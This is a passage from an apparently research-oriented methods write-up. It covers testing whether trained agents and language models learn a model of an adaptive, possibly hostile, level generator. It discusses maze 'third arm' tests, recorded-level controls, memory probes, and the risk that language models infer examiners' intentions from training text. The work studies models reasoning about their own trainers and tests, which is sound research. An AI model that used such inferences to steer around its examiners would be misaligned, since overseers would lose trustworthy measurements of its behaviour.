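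| Helpful generator or coin, third arm out of reach | Enters an old arm | Enters an old arm | Enters an old arm |
| Hostile generator, third arm within reach | Enters an old arm | Enters an old arm | Enters and may choose any of the three |
| Altered representation | Changed frequencies affect which arm it picks | A changed rule affects its choices in familiar mazes | A changed goal affects whether it skips in the new maze |

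The rows with the third arm matter most, because a reactive model can match an agent model on many of the other rows. But a single new arm would not exclude every possible rule. For example, a student could have learned to skip whenever a long arm appears and the source has repeatedly moved the exit away from the student. To make such explanations less plausible, the experimenters would need several new building blocks, including some that look harmless but help the hostile generator.

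### How the test could mislead

The recordings may be easier or harder than the live levels, so a difference between the groups could come from the difficulty of their training rather than from whether the levels reacted. Suppose a hostile generator made a recording for a student that usually went left. Most of the exits in it will be on the right, so a new student that goes right will do very well. A live generator would have held that student to a success rate of at most half. To control for this, the experimenters can balance the recordings between those made for students that favoured left and those made for students that favoured right, and compare groups with similar success rates in training.

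A recording from a very similar student causes the opposite problem. If both students usually make the same choices, the recorded exits seem to respond to the second student almost as they did to the first. The second student could learn to model the generator as reactive from levels that never reacted to it. The experimenters would have to measure how well the second student's choices predict the recorded exits.

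Garg's method measures how much information the memory contains but doesn't test whether the student uses it. The intervention does, but a large shift may put the memory into a state that never occurs naturally, and the student may then behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the generator.

A student could also fail the third-arm test despite having an agent model. It might not apply what it learned on the practice levels to the generator's mazes, or its network might handle any unfamiliar combination badly. Good results on three-arm practice levels would make these explanations less likely without ruling them out. A student trained without the skip option might also correctly infer where the exit is but have no way to show it.

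Language models pose a different problem because their training text already describes examiners, opponents and training methods. A model might correctly expect a hostile test-setter to put the exit out of reach without having learned this from its own generator. Experimenters should test the same model before and after training with the generator, and compare live training with training on recordings. They could also reward the generator for something that ordinary text would not lead a model to expect, such as making the student's answers contain the digit 7, and leave all descriptions of the generator's purpose out of the prompts. The student's prompt would also need to include several past tasks and the student's own results, because otherwise the student could not observe how the generator reacts.

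The probes need an extra control for language models, because the wording of a task may reveal where it came from. Garg re-examined four influential studies that had used probes to argue that language models represent things like geography, truth and the demographics of their users. Some of the claims held up against a baseline computed from the input text alone, but the text largely explained others.
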